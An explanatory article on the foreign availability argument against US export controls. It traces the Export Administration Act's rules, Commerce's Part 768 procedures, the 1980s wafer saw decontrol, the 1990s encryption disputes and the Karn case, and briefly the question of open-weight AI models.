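# Foreign availability as an argument against export controls, from 1990s encryption to open-weight AI models

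## What is the foreign availability argument?

An export control is a legal restriction on sending an item out of a country or giving it to foreigners. A controlled American item has foreign availability when comparable items are available outside US control in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The foreign availability argument is that buyers can then get a comparable item elsewhere, so the control only makes the American seller lose a sale. Congress wrote a version of this idea into the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA).

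The argument has been central to two disputes over American software. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so outsiders cannot read it. Software companies responded with surveys of foreign products, which they argued made the restrictions futile. Officials disagreed, and when they moved encryption to a more lenient control list at the end of 1996, they exempted it from the foreign availability rules. Since 2025, opponents of restrictions on American frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) have pointed to DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, Chinese models that anyone can download. The two sides disagree about how closely those models match the American ones and whether buyers can count on their successors.

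### The argument in steps

The National Academies report *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists two official purposes of US export controls. One is to withhold goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms US security. The other is to further American foreign policy. The argument below uses the military purpose as its example.

1. The control has a purpose, such as keeping a foreign army from gaining a capability.
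2. It serves that purpose by denying the army an item.
3. The army can get an equivalent from a supplier whom the United States does not control.
4. So the denial fails. The army gains the capability anyway, the American company loses the sale, and the control has achieved nothing.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Suppose an American company makes a night-vision camera that can pick out a vehicle at five kilometers, and the US government forbids its sale to a certain army. A company in a third country also makes night-vision cameras. The argument holds if that company will sell the army, this year, as many five-kilometer cameras as the army wants.

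But suppose the foreign camera reaches only two kilometers. The army can now see at night, but the control still denies it another three kilometers of range, which may decide a battle. Or the foreign camera might be just as good, but its maker produces only fifty a year and the army needs five thousand. Or the maker might have a prototype but no factory, so the army waits three years for something the Americans could have shipped at once. Or the camera might be good, plentiful and on sale, but the maker's own government also requires an export license and refuses to grant one for that army, so the army can't buy from either country.

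Part 768 of the US Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations sets four criteria for foreign availability. The foreign item must be available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality.

How much a shortfall matters depends on the purpose identified in the first step. Delaying an army by three years is a success if officials only wanted that much time, but not if they hoped to deny it the technology permanently. The argument does not apply to some purposes at all. If officials value licensing because it requires companies to show them what they are building, they still get that information when a rival product is available abroad.

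The fourth step includes a claim about cost, and the evidence on it predates both software disputes. The National Academies traced industry's concern about economic harm from export controls almost entirely to restrictions that America's allies did not share. If every maker of the camera is under the same rule, no rival picks up the lost sale. A government faced with foreign availability can therefore try to persuade the other suppliers' governments to join the control instead of giving it up.

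The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged that course toward China in *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020), which opens by warning that ineffective controls create only "an illusion of security protection". CNAS put the American share of world research and development in 2017 at 28 percent. The smaller that share, the more often another country can make a controlled item.

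An export control may also help create the foreign supply that later undermines it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study of American encryption policy, cited an earlier finding that embargoes on technology for commercial aircraft and jet engines had encouraged foreign competitors to build relationships with the airlines that American companies could not serve. By the time Washington lifted such controls, those competitors might already have the advantage. The report also noted that strong foreign competition had appeared in several other high-technology industries at about the same time as strict American controls, but that the timing alone did not prove the controls were the cause.

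### Licenses, lists and agencies

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or, in many cases, to release it to a foreign national. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, where it is going and who will use it. Two departments issue most licenses. The State Department licenses military items, which are on the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licenses items with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" items), which are on the Commerce Control List.

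Within Commerce, the job belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) in the 1990s. BIS chairs a decision-making process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), which prepares background reports for Congress. The EAA lapsed in 1994, and successive presidents kept its rules in force, mostly by executive order, until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which is now the legal basis of Commerce's controls.

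The State Department decided which list a product fell under, and its decision mattered a great deal to companies with borderline products. The National Research Council compared the two lists as they stood in 1996.

| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Arms Export Control Act | Export Administration Act |
| What it covers | Broad categories of "inherently military" items, whatever their end use | Items that meet stated performance parameters |
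| Time allowed for a decision | No limit | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusing a license | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high likelihood of diversion to a forbidden country |
| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |
| Foreign availability | A factor only if the State Department chose to consider it | A factor by law |

The last row matters most here because most strong encryption was on the Munitions List until the end of 1996. Even if a company showed that foreigners sold the same product, the State Department was free to ignore the evidence.

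An export also need not cross a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the term, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A release can happen in conversation or when a foreign person sees the code on a screen. The rule is meant to control knowledge. A foreign engineer who learns a controlled design in Ohio can reproduce it at home, and a rule that covered only physical shipments would miss that.

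Under the Munitions List rules of the 1990s, a cryptographer who discussed advanced work at an American conference with foreigners in the audience could in theory face penalties for exporting without a license, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Encryption Export Controls*. The National Research Council found that officials did not generally enforce such rules, though people could still break them unknowingly.

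Today's Commerce rules treat encryption software differently from most other software, which is no longer subject to the rules once it is published. Posting encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach is an export unless whoever posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfer. A printed book of encryption source code is exempt, but the same code on a disk remains subject to the rules until its publisher meets further conditions.

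### Encryption and key length

Encryption combines a procedure, called an algorithm, with a key, a secret string of bits (ones and zeros). An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm but lacks the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key, the length that American companies could generally export in the mid-1990s, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found such a key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, the National Research Council reported. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same machine would have needed roughly 2,700 years.

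The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a cipher with a 56-bit key that the US government published in 1977 for its own unclassified data and that companies around the world copied. It was based on an IBM design with a 128-bit key. IBM reportedly shortened the key after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for American communications intelligence, and critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could still break. By the 1990s DES was the obvious benchmark for comparing American and foreign products, because its design was public and it was stronger than what most American companies could freely export.

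The NSA has an interest in export controls on encryption because it intercepts foreign communications, and unencrypted messages are far easier to read. It already accepted losing the communications of a few foreign governments that had excellent ciphers of their own. Strong encryption built into ordinary office software would be a much larger loss, because it would protect people who had never thought about security.

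The National Research Council concluded that export controls on encryption had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, though senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose ground anyway. The other was to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since a company seeking a license had to explain to officials what its product could do. Neither purpose fits the simple foreign availability argument well. A foreign product defeats a policy of delay only if people adopt it soon, and the monitoring did not depend on keeping encryption from anyone.

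In one respect, though, the argument suits software better than cameras, because copies of a program are perfect and cost almost nothing. The committee pointed out that a single copy taken abroad could be used to make an unlimited number of others. Scarcity abroad can keep a control on cameras effective, but it will rarely do so for software once a good foreign version exists. The open questions are whether the foreign version is good and whether people will use it.

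### Weights, open and closed

The essential part of an AI model, its weights, is also easy to copy. The weights are an enormous set of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers work together, make up the entire functioning model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough computing hardware.

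An open-weight model is one whose developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. Users of a closed model instead send prompts over the internet to the developer or one of its partners and get replies, without ever seeing the weights. American export law may treat the two very differently. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, but it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything.

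Closed models also differ in practice, because their developer can turn a customer away or withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic withdrew two of its models on June 12, 2026, when a government order barred foreign nationals from using them. Complying meant disabling the models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce had lifted the restrictions by June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

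Once a model's weights are public, copies sit on other people's machines, in countries with different laws, and keep working even if the developer deletes the original, changes its mind or goes bankrupt. A government can ban further downloads from sites within its reach, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. A foreign open-weight model therefore stays available with the abilities it had at release, though its developer can still keep its next model closed.

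## What did the Export Administration Act require when an item was available abroad?

In its final form, the EAA required the Commerce Secretary to stop demanding a license for an item after finding that it was available abroad. The President could keep a national security control for up to 18 months despite that finding. Congress developed this rule over about two decades.

### How the rule developed

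The Export Administration Act of 1969 let the President refuse exports to a threatening country "regardless of their availability" elsewhere. If officials required a license for an item despite its availability abroad, they only had to give Congress their reasons in the next quarterly report, as far as security and foreign policy allowed. This requirement was weak, but according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the Act was the first in which Congress recommended that licensing officials consider foreign availability.

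Congress reversed the default in the *Export Administration Amendments of 1977*. The President could no longer impose a national security control on goods that he determined were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and at comparable quality, unless he had adequate evidence that going without the control would harm national security. In that case, he had to describe the evidence to Congress and start negotiations with the supplier countries to end the foreign supply. But the ban applied only if the President determined that the goods were available abroad, and the provision gave companies no procedure for requesting a determination.

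The *Export Administration Act of 1979* extended the ban to foreign policy controls and required the Commerce Secretary to keep reviewing what was available abroad. The Secretary also had to approve a license for a particular sale if refusing it would achieve nothing because the buyer could get the item elsewhere, again unless the President objected. The Secretary needed reliable evidence beyond the company's own word, such as a physical examination, an informed expert's opinion or intelligence.

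Congress shifted that burden in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* by requiring the Secretary to accept an applicant's written claim if reasonable evidence supported it and no reliable evidence contradicted it. Catalogues, photographs and trade articles could count as evidence. Congress also created an Office of Foreign Availability within Commerce, required the Secretary to consult the Defense Secretary, and put a time limit on the President's negotiations.

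Under the 1979 text, the Secretary's test was whether the foreign item was of "sufficient quality". The 1985 amendments changed this to "comparable quality", which may have made foreign availability harder to prove. For example, a foreign night-vision camera with a range of two kilometers might be sufficient for an army that fights in narrow valleys, but it is hardly comparable to an American one with a range of five. The change may only have been meant to make the wording consistent, since the general ban on the President had used "comparable in quality" since 1977.

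Congress added deadlines later in the 1980s. Under *The Export Administration Act of 1979* as amended, the Secretary had four months after receiving a license applicant's claim of foreign availability to decide it, and one more month to publish the result. If the Secretary missed the publication deadline, the license requirement ended.

Under a separate amendment, controls that the United States maintained alone expired after six months. The government could renew such a control only if the Secretary had found that there was no foreign availability or if the President was negotiating with other countries to adopt it, and negotiations justified only two renewals. A failure to investigate therefore favored the exporter, because the control could lapse without a finding.

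### Two kinds of control

Section 4(c) of the EAA contained the general ban on controlling items that were available abroad. The ban covered both national security and foreign policy controls, and from 1985 it applied only where the foreign supply would "render the controls ineffective in achieving their purposes". Section 5(f) set the detailed rules for national security controls, and section 6(h) set those for foreign policy controls.

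Under the Act, national security controls had a purely military purpose. Section 5(f) distinguished "controlled countries", broadly the Communist states of the time, from all others. For either group, a finding of foreign availability ended the license requirement unless the President intervened. It also ended the requirement for less capable versions of the item, since it made little sense to control those once the better product was free of controls. However, if a buyer in a controlled country diverted American goods to a forbidden use, the Secretary had to refuse that buyer further controlled goods even if foreign suppliers sold them.

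Foreign policy controls have more varied purposes, such as pressing a government to stop sheltering terrorists. Under section 6(h), the President first had to seek other governments' cooperation. If he had not secured it within six months, the Secretary had to consider foreign availability and, if the item was found to be available abroad, approve license applications that met the other requirements. The President could not override that finding on his own. Controls that carried out treaty obligations were exempt from these limits, but he needed a new law to impose any other foreign policy control free of them.

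Some foreign policy controls are meant mainly to express disapproval, which they can do even when the target country can buy the item elsewhere. But where the target could switch to foreign goods at little or no cost, Congress told the President in section 6(a) to show American displeasure through diplomacy instead, for example by making public statements or withdrawing an ambassador.

### How a claim proceeds

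The procedure for national security controls is in Part 768 of the Commerce Department's regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Part 768 has not been repealed, but it excludes the encryption products that moved from the Munitions List in 1996.

1. **Someone files.** Anyone may ask BIS at any time to decontrol an item. A company that has been refused a license has 90 days to argue that foreign availability should reverse the refusal. A technical advisory committee, which brings together industry and government experts on a class of goods, may certify that an item is available to a controlled country. The Secretary may also start a case unprompted.
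2. **BIS screens the evidence.** A claim should name the foreign product and its maker, compare its performance with the American product's, estimate production and demand, and say how far the foreign product depends on American technology and parts. BIS opens an assessment once it has enough evidence to believe that foreign availability may exist.
3. **Other agencies contribute.** BIS publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for what they know. It also looks for evidence from manufacturers, foreign governments and trade fairs.
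4. **The Secretary decides.** BIS recommends a finding and the Secretary makes it. The Secretary considers the other departments' views but does not need their consent.
5. **The finding takes effect.** If foreign availability exists, the Secretary removes the license requirement or approves the disputed license, unless the President overrides the finding or there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. If it does not exist, the control stays and the claimant may appeal.

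A company's claim should lead to a decision within four months and a published result within five. A committee's certification gets an answer within 90 days, and the Secretary's own cases have no deadline. Under the EAA, the four months ran from the day the Secretary received a license applicant's claim, but under Part 768 they run from the day BIS opens the assessment, so BIS has no deadline for the screening that comes first.

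A company that disputes a refused license also gets less than one that secures decontrol. Approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in the company's claim. The Secretary will refuse even those if the shipment would be large enough to defeat the control. Otherwise companies could undo a control one order at a time, each arguing that its own shipment made little difference.

### The four criteria

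BIS may recommend a finding of foreign availability only if the item meets all four criteria.

| Criterion | Definition | Examples of useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item itself or can obtain it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, a letter from a foreign official saying that the government will not block the sale |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The maker's name and address, proof that it has no financial link to an American company, a list of components and their origins |
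| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the control, or the refusal of a license, ineffective | Serial production, inventories, spare factory capacity, an expert estimate of the country's needs |
| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics in the Commerce Control List entry and matches the American one in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the control's purpose | A sample, manuals for both products, an independent comparison |

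BIS usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion. A catalogue suggests that a company offers a product, but it doesn't prove that the company has built many or that they work as advertised. Under the EAA the Secretary could also consider cost, durability and the supply of spare parts, which matter to a buyer who plans to run a machine for ten years.

Availability in fact depends partly on other governments' export controls. An item is ordinarily not "available" to a friendly country that can get it only under license from a government that cooperates with American controls. For controlled countries, the amended EAA treated an item as available if any producing country left its export unrestricted or restricted it ineffectively. The item's presence on an international control list was not enough to prove that a restriction was effective.

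For a controlled country, BIS measures the quantity available abroad against the country's military needs, because the control is meant to limit its military potential. If a hostile army needs 200 machine tools of a certain kind and the country's civilian factories would buy 10,000, foreign makers that can deliver 300 to the army meet the quantity criterion, since the army can get all it needs without American tools. If the army needs 6,000, a foreign supply of 5,000 may fall short, regardless of civilian demand. A company may know its foreign rivals' output well but not know what a foreign army requires. BIS therefore asks the Defense and State Departments and other agencies to analyze military needs, which leaves a claimant dependent on officials who may oppose the claim.

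The requirement of comparable quality is also demanding. A foreign product that performs as well as the American one may still not meet it if it takes a different technological approach or wears out sooner. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses a looser standard, "similar quality", to decide whether exports to friendly countries qualify for faster licensing. For those exports, the foreign item need only be "substantially alike" in key characteristics, but it must also be available to the buyer without effective restrictions.

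### The national security override

Under the national security override, the President may keep a control on an item that meets all four criteria if he decides that removing the control would harm national security. Nobody can appeal the override, but it comes with duties and a time limit.

While an override lasted, the government had to negotiate actively with the supplying countries to end the foreign availability. If a company or the Secretary had started the case, the government also had to notify committees in both houses of Congress and publish the President's reasons and an estimate of the economic cost. An override lasted six months. The President could extend it by up to 12 more months if he certified to Congress that the talks were progressing and that decontrol would still harm security.

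If the supplier countries agree in the talks to restrict the item, the United States keeps its own control and drops the license requirement for exports to the countries that agreed. If the suppliers refuse, BIS must decontrol the item for the destinations in the assessment. The override therefore gives the President time to persuade other suppliers to stop selling the item, but it does not let him keep an ineffective control indefinitely on the ground that the item is dangerous.

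### The wafer saw case

Automatic wafer saws, which chipmakers use to cut silicon wafers, were the first goods that Commerce decontrolled because of foreign availability. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, described the case in *Export Controls* (1988).

The United States and its allies had restricted exports of militarily significant commercial goods to the Soviet bloc since 1949. They did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), whose members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. To find foreign availability, Commerce had to reach four conclusions about the saws:

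- **Comparable quality:** a foreign saw matched the controlled American saws in the characteristics that mattered for the control.
- **Non-US source:** the foreign saw was not of American origin, so American export controls did not reach it.
- **Available in fact:** at least one of the countries under the restrictions could obtain it.
- **Sufficient quantity:** foreign suppliers could meet the Soviet bloc's military needs. They did not have to satisfy every Soviet chip factory.

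Commerce published a positive determination on July 8, 1986, making it the government's official position that refusing the saws to the Soviet bloc was ineffective. Six days later it announced that exporters no longer needed a license to sell the saws within the non-Communist world. They still needed one to sell to the Soviet bloc, because the administration wanted COCOM's agreement first. The COCOM process took eight months, including two to clear the American delegation's instructions, which Commerce and Defense disagreed over. Commerce lifted the license requirement for the Soviet bloc on March 18, 1987.

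The 1985 amendments did not specify how to reconcile a finding of foreign availability with America's commitments to its allies. GAO supported seeking COCOM's agreement. Congress later allowed up to four months for the COCOM review and barred Commerce from requiring a license more than nine months after receiving a claim of foreign availability.

### What happened to the other claims

Commerce had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and completed nine. Only two ended in decontrol because of foreign availability.

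| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Decontrolled because of foreign availability | Automatic wafer saws; uncooled infrared laser detectors |
| No license needed under the existing rules | Floppy disks; two kinds of laboratory spectrometer |
| No foreign availability, control kept | Winchester disk drives; aerial film; digitally controlled office switching systems; alignment machines for chipmaking |

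The unfinished cases suggest that foreign availability was more common than these results indicate. Defense had commented on ten drafts that Commerce had not yet acted on, and in all ten Commerce's analysts had initially found foreign availability. Counting the six cases that had passed that stage, the analysts had initially found it in 13 of 16. GAO did not judge whether their findings were sound, and they may have begun with the most promising items. Still, unfinished cases explain the small number of decontrols as much as failed claims do.

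Commerce cleared some of the backlog over the next few months. By early January 1988, it had also decontrolled some ship propellers and the chemical isopropyl N-(3-chlorophenyl) carbamate. It had stopped requiring licenses within the non-Communist world for certain wire bonders, which attach wires to chips, and certain jig grinders, which are precision machine tools.

Companies seem to have responded to the program's early results. Only ten of the 35 assessments came from industry, and seven of those began after March 1987, the month Commerce allowed the wafer saws to be sold to the Soviet bloc. Company officials had said that industry would not use the program unless it led to decontrol.

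Commerce's own standard for foreign availability cases was 90 days, but the nine completed cases averaged 16 months, and one open case had been in progress for almost four years. The longest stage was gathering evidence and writing a draft, which took a median of seven months, partly because foreign companies do not readily share details of their products. The Office of Foreign Availability was also understaffed, with 19 of its 26 authorized staff in May 1987.

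Disputes with Defense accounted for much of the rest. Defense often challenged drafts that found foreign availability but had never challenged one that found none. Commerce believed it could publish over Defense's objections, but GAO concluded that it was reluctant to do so. In one case, more than three years had passed since Defense replied. Commerce denied being reluctant and argued that fully considering Defense's evidence best served national security.

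Neither department fully shared its evidence. Commerce invited Defense to read its files at Commerce's offices. Defense replied that it lacked the staff for that and wanted photocopies, which Commerce declined to make for entire case files. Defense sent its own comments without supporting documents. Before July 1987, Commerce generally did not tell other agencies about an assessment until it sent them a draft. GAO recommended full sharing and clearer rules on evidence, and Part 768 now includes a long list of examples of evidence that BIS has found useful.

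Four of the disputes led to requests for a presidential override. The President declined three, which concerned wire bonders, jig grinders and 16-bit microcomputers, and on June 29, 1987, the National Security Advisor directed Commerce to begin decontrol. The wire bonders were not decontrolled until December, partly because Defense produced new information that it said disproved foreign availability. COCOM freed the microcomputers for sale to the Soviet bloc in October as part of a broader review of computers. When GAO reported in February 1988, Commerce had still not published the notice that would free the microcomputers for sale to friendly countries, because the complexity of the regulatory language had delayed its lawyers and Defense.

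By then both houses of Congress had passed bills that would end a license requirement if Commerce missed its deadline. The Defense Department told GAO that such a rule could release strategic goods without thorough analysis. Congress adopted the rule anyway, so Commerce could no longer keep a control in place by leaving an applicant's claim undecided.

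## Why was encryption kept outside the foreign availability rules?

Encryption companies could never use the procedure that lifted export controls on wafer saws. Until the end of 1996, most strong encryption was on the Munitions List, where officials had no duty to consider foreign availability. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List, he exempted it from the rules that would have imposed that duty.

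### The Munitions List and the Karn case

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President decides which items are "defense articles", and those items make up the Munitions List. The list's entry for encryption covered software able to keep information secret, so even an ordinary office program could fall under it.

The State Department made some exceptions. In the early 1990s it transferred nine narrow kinds of encryption product to Commerce, including smart cards and the encryption in cash machines. It also set up a faster procedure for mass-market software and generally allowed exports with 40-bit keys. But these exceptions were at officials' discretion, and a company whose product fell outside them could not force a decision by proving that foreigners sold the same thing.

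Exporters could not get a court to take encryption products off the U.S. Munitions List, because Congress had amended the Arms Export Control Act in 1989 to bar courts from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles. Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tested the limits of that bar in court.

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether its rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. Officials said the rules did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and officials told him it was a defense article. In its final refusal, the Department of State (1995) explained that it controlled the diskette because the software could encrypt messages, regardless of any information it conveyed. A user could turn the text files into a working program with little effort.

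Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, federal judge Richey (1996) dismissed his claim that the classification was arbitrary. Karn had argued that the bar on judicial review protected only the list's general descriptions, so courts could still decide whether a particular diskette fitted them. Richey replied that this would let every exporter who disliked a classification sue.

The bar did not cover constitutional claims, so Karn could still argue that the control violated his freedom of speech. Richey assumed that source code was protected speech, then asked whether the control served an important government interest and restricted speech no more than necessary. Karn answered that the ciphers on his diskette were already widely available abroad, or so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, and wrote that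 even if it were a factual dispute, it was "not one into which this Court can or will delve".

Richey added that Karn could not genuinely deny that foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from without the controls. This standard is much easier for the government to meet than the one in the EAA, because a control can reduce the number of products abroad without denying anyone good encryption. Under the EAA, that failure would have been grounds for ending the control.

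Moving encryption to Commerce's list would not necessarily have given Karn a better chance in court. The National Research Council counted access to a judge among the advantages of that list, but Richey pointed out that the EAA restricted judicial review too. An appeals court had already refused to review Commerce's decision that an exporter's laser mirrors were on its list. An encryption company would have benefited more clearly from the Commerce Secretary's duty to act on foreign availability.

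### What Executive Order 13026 switched off

Clinton removed that advantage on November 15, 1996. In a memorandum, he ordered all encryption products moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, except those designed or adapted for military use. Executive Order 13026, issued the same day, set the terms on which Commerce would control them. The transfer took effect on December 30. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) made clear that the transfer did not free any product from control.

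The EAA had lapsed, and Clinton was keeping its rules in force under emergency powers, which presumably explains how he could set aside provisions Congress had written. He set aside by name section 4(c), the general ban on controlling items available abroad, and the parts of section 6(h) that applied the same principle to foreign policy controls. He also set aside "all other analogous provisions", which would include section 5(f) on national security controls.

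Commerce was about to control encryption for both national security and foreign policy reasons, so a finding of foreign availability under either set of rules could have ended a license requirement. The foreign policy rules were the greater threat to the control because the President could not override a finding under them on his own.

The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability when deciding whether to grant a license or remove controls, but he did not have to consider or act on it. Even if a company proved that ten foreign firms sold an identical product, he could refuse the license. The order also created no rights that a company could enforce in court.

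Clinton could have left the rules in place and relied on the national security override, at least for national security controls. But an override applies only after a finding about a particular item, and it requires negotiations and has a time limit. The waiver in Executive Order 13026 came before any finding and had neither condition. It covered any nonmilitary encryption product that was on the Munitions List that day or would have been.

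The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) then changed Part 768 to match, stating that the transferred products "shall not be subject to any mandatory foreign availability review procedures". Because this excludes only "mandatory" procedures, the Secretary can still choose to look at the evidence. BXA also limited Part 768 to national security controls, and added that officials could separately consider how a finding affected a foreign policy control. The exclusion, which was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text of Part 768 in May 2026, does not cover encryption products that the State Department had released before the order.

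After the transfer, Karn applied to Commerce for a license and Commerce refused. He went back to court with his constitutional claims, and the judge ordered a hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the hearing was limited to whether the diskette and the printed code differed materially as ways of producing a working encryption system. Its scope did not include what foreigners could already get from other suppliers.

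### Was the waiver justified?

Clinton gave two reasons for the waiver. He said that exports could harm American interests "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources, and that nobody could argue about foreign availability in public or in court without exposing classified information.

The argument about harm is strongest for mass-market software. A foreign program is so easy to copy that it could meet Part 768's quantity criterion even if almost nobody used it. American companies held 75 percent of the world software market, according to Cantwell (1993), a member of Congress who wanted to relax the controls. The same cipher could therefore deny the NSA many more messages if it were built into a leading American word processor rather than an obscure foreign program.

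The waiver also protected a bargain that Clinton was offering the industry. He wanted companies to adopt key recovery, a system that lets officials with legal authority decrypt a user's messages without the user's cooperation. For two years, BXA would let a company export 56-bit products without key recovery if the company committed to developing or marketing products that had it, and BXA would check its progress every six months. Companies would have had little reason to make that commitment if they could have freed DES products from the controls by proving that foreigners sold them. Clinton did not list protecting this bargain among his reasons for the waiver, but he did say the controls could promote key recovery.

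The secrecy argument was that ruling on foreign availability claims could reveal which foreign products the NSA could break. Suppose a company claims that a foreign program is as good as its own, but the NSA has found a flaw that lets it read the foreign program's messages. The claim should fail for lack of comparable quality. If officials explain why, the foreign maker will fix the flaw or its customers will switch to something better. Even if officials don't explain, the rejection may expose the flaw, because Commerce has to publish its findings. If a claim looked sound on the public evidence but was rejected, readers could guess that the foreign product had a hidden weakness. After a few dozen findings, they might have a fair list of such products.

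This is a good reason to keep the evidence, and perhaps the findings, secret, but a weaker reason to free the Secretary from acting on them. Part 768 already required BIS to gather information from intelligence agencies and classified databases, and the courts had little power to review the result. The Secretary could have studied the secret evidence, found that a foreign product was as good, and lifted the control without explaining why. In that case, only the argument about harm supports keeping the control.

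Opponents of the controls could also read the argument about harm as an admission, because officials who could show that foreign encryption was scarce or inferior would not have needed a rule that made its quality irrelevant. But officials conceded nothing by writing "are or appear to be available." Lawyers often argue the same way, that their client should win even if the other side's facts are right.

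The industry was still arguing the point in June 1999, when Bruce Heiman, counsel for the lobbying group Americans for Computer Privacy, told the *New York Times* that the government "must concede" that foreign products were of comparable quality. His remark is in the hearing record published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002).

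A better criticism is that the waiver let officials avoid deciding whether comparable encryption was available abroad. Under the EAA, Commerce would have had to answer a company's claim and publish the result. Without that duty, each side could keep citing its own evidence. Senator John Kerry complained at the same hearing that he had received conflicting information for several years, and that Congress had spent its time debating whether a mature foreign market existed.

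### The Cantwell bill

Members of Congress tried several times to write a binding test for encryption. Representative Maria Cantwell introduced the first of these bills in November 1993, three years before the waiver. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3627* (1993) would have given the Commerce Secretary sole authority over nonmilitary encryption. It would also have barred him from requiring a license for software that was "generally available, as is" and designed for the buyer to install, or for software in the public domain. The only exceptions were embargoes and similar emergency measures.

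"Generally available" meant that a seller offered the software commercially to anyone, without restriction. A program sold in American computer stores would have qualified even if nobody abroad made anything like it. For other encryption software, the Secretary would have had to allow civilian exports to any country where foreign-controlled banks could already receive software of similar capability. He could have refused only on substantial evidence that the software would be put to military or terrorist use, or re-exported without authorization.

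Cantwell introduced the bill because of foreign competition. She told the House that more than 200 foreign products were on the market and that American companies could lose $6 billion to $9 billion a year. She also argued that the government could not keep American software in the country, because a traveler could carry it out on a floppy disk in a coat pocket or someone could send it abroad by modem in a few minutes.

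If Cantwell was right about the floppy disk, comparing American products with foreign ones had little point, since foreigners could already get the American ones. Her test also avoided the problem of secrecy, because anyone can check whether a program is on sale, and the answer doesn't reveal which ciphers the NSA can break.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the provision on May 18, 1994, as part of a larger bill to replace the EAA. *Encryption Dispute Persists as Export-Control Bill Advances* (Odessey, 1994) reported that the NSA opposed it. The House Intelligence Committee gutted it in June, according to a chronology in *HR 3937 now a dead end; House Rules Comm results* (Safdar, 1994), written for the campaign group Voters Telecomm Watch. Supporters then won a committee vote that would have let Cantwell propose it again on the House floor.

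On July 20 Vice President Al Gore offered Cantwell a compromise. In his letter, Gore (1994) promised two studies of the controls and a reassessment based on their results. He also promised to work with industry on a voluntary, exportable form of key escrow, in which a third party holds a spare key for use under legal authority. He did not promise to relax any control, and he told her that the administration disagreed about how much the controls were hurting American companies. Cantwell dropped her amendment the next day.

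### The SAFE Act and the PROTECT Act

The 1997 version of Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, in *House Report 105-108*, used a similar test, repeating Cantwell's wording about software that was "generally available, as is". The 1999 version added a true foreign availability test for strong encryption. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have required the Commerce Secretary to allow a civilian export if he determined that comparable encryption was commercially available from a foreign supplier without effective restrictions.

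This test was easier to meet than the one in Part 768 because it did not require availability in sufficient quantity. Officials would have had 15 days to check that the product worked as described. The Secretary could still have blocked exports to particular buyers on substantial evidence of military or terrorist use, and the President could have banned exports to terrorist countries or as part of an embargo. But the bill gave the President no general power to override a finding.

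Goodlatte's bill had 257 cosponsors by June 1999, including a majority of each party in the House. Five committees reported it between April and July of that year, but two of them, Armed Services and Intelligence, reversed its effect. Each wrote a version that gave the President sole authority over encryption exports. He could have refused any export as contrary to national security, without court review. Foreign availability would have become a matter for an advisory board of officials and industry representatives. The House Rules Committee was supposed to choose which version went to the floor, but the bill got no further.

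Senator John McCain's Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act, introduced in April 1999, gave a similar board more influence. The bill would have freed exports of products with keys of up to 64 bits. A company could have exported a stronger product without an individual license if the board determined that such products were generally or publicly available, or that a comparable one would soon be available abroad. Because the foreign product did not have to be available yet, the board could have acted before American companies lost sales to it.

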